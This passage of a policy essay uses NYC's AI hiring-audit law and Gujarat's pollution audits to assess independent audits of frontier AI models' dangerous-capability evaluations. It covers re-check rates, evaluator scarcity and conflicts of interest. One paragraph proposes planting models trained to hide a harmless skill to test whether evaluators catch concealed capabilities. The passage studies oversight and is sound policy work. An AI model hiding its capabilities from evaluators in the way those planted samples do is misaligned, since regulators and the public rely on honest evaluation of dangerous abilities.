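Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing data could often have put tools below 0.8 in this way. The auditors in such cases may have reported nothing false. They calculated the required number correctly from incomplete records, but it gave little idea of how the tool treated all applicants.

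According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors studied in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also feared that the law's loose wording would let less scrupulous firms pick favourable figures.

The city's supervision was weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The agency relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Officials also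 hadn't consulted the city's technology office when they judged possible violations.

The 17 cases were only potential violations, and the Comptroller has no power to rule on them. Still, a supervisor who finds one problem where another reader finds 17 is unlikely to deter careless auditing. The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised better complaint handling, more staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities.

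Accreditation might have improved the weakest of these audits, but it would not have made employers admit that the law applied to them or made the agency read the reports carefully. A law on frontier models could avoid the first problem by defining the models it covers by a measure outsiders can check, such as the computing power used in training, and by requiring developers to file every report with a regulator. Bias audits also had an advantage over threshold determinations, because everyone could at least calculate the same ratio from the same data.

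### Few developers, few evaluators and outcomes nobody sees

The Gujarat study covered 473 plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. If six frontier developers each made four threshold determinations a year, repeating a random 20% of the 24 would mean about five checks. Even if 29% of the reports were false, as under Gujarat's old system, there would be an 18% chance that all five checks found nothing wrong (0.71⁵ ≈ 0.18). An evaluator responsible for a quarter of the determinations would face roughly one check a year, too few to tell whether it was careless or unlucky.

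The small number also makes it feasible for a regulator to check all 24. Repeating every test in full would be expensive, but confirming the model version, the settings and a sample of transcripts would cost much less. Duflo and colleagues add that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but caution that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.

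Random assignment works less well when there are few evaluators. If a state had four qualified evaluators and two had recently worked for a developer, only two could take the job, and the developer could easily guess which it would get. Scarcity also makes it harder to withdraw a licence. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. Training more evaluators may therefore increase independence as much as adding another conflict-of-interest rule would.

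The hardest difference to overcome is that pollution can be measured at the outlet, while a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen may never lead to an event that officials can trace. Economic theory offers a partial substitute for such measurement. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's proposal that a supervisor secretly change what an auditor is meant to observe and see whether the auditor reports the change. This was unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varied by itself and the colleges could measure it. For AI, the blind samples suggested earlier for laboratories, which are models trained to hide a harmless skill, would serve the same purpose. But an evaluator that found the hidden skill could still misjudge a dangerous ability that no one had planted.

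Connecticut could soon try some of this on less dangerous systems. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations, according to AI Frontiers. If enough companies took part, the state could randomly assign verifiers to half of them, let the other half choose their own, and have a separate team repeat some of the tests in both groups.
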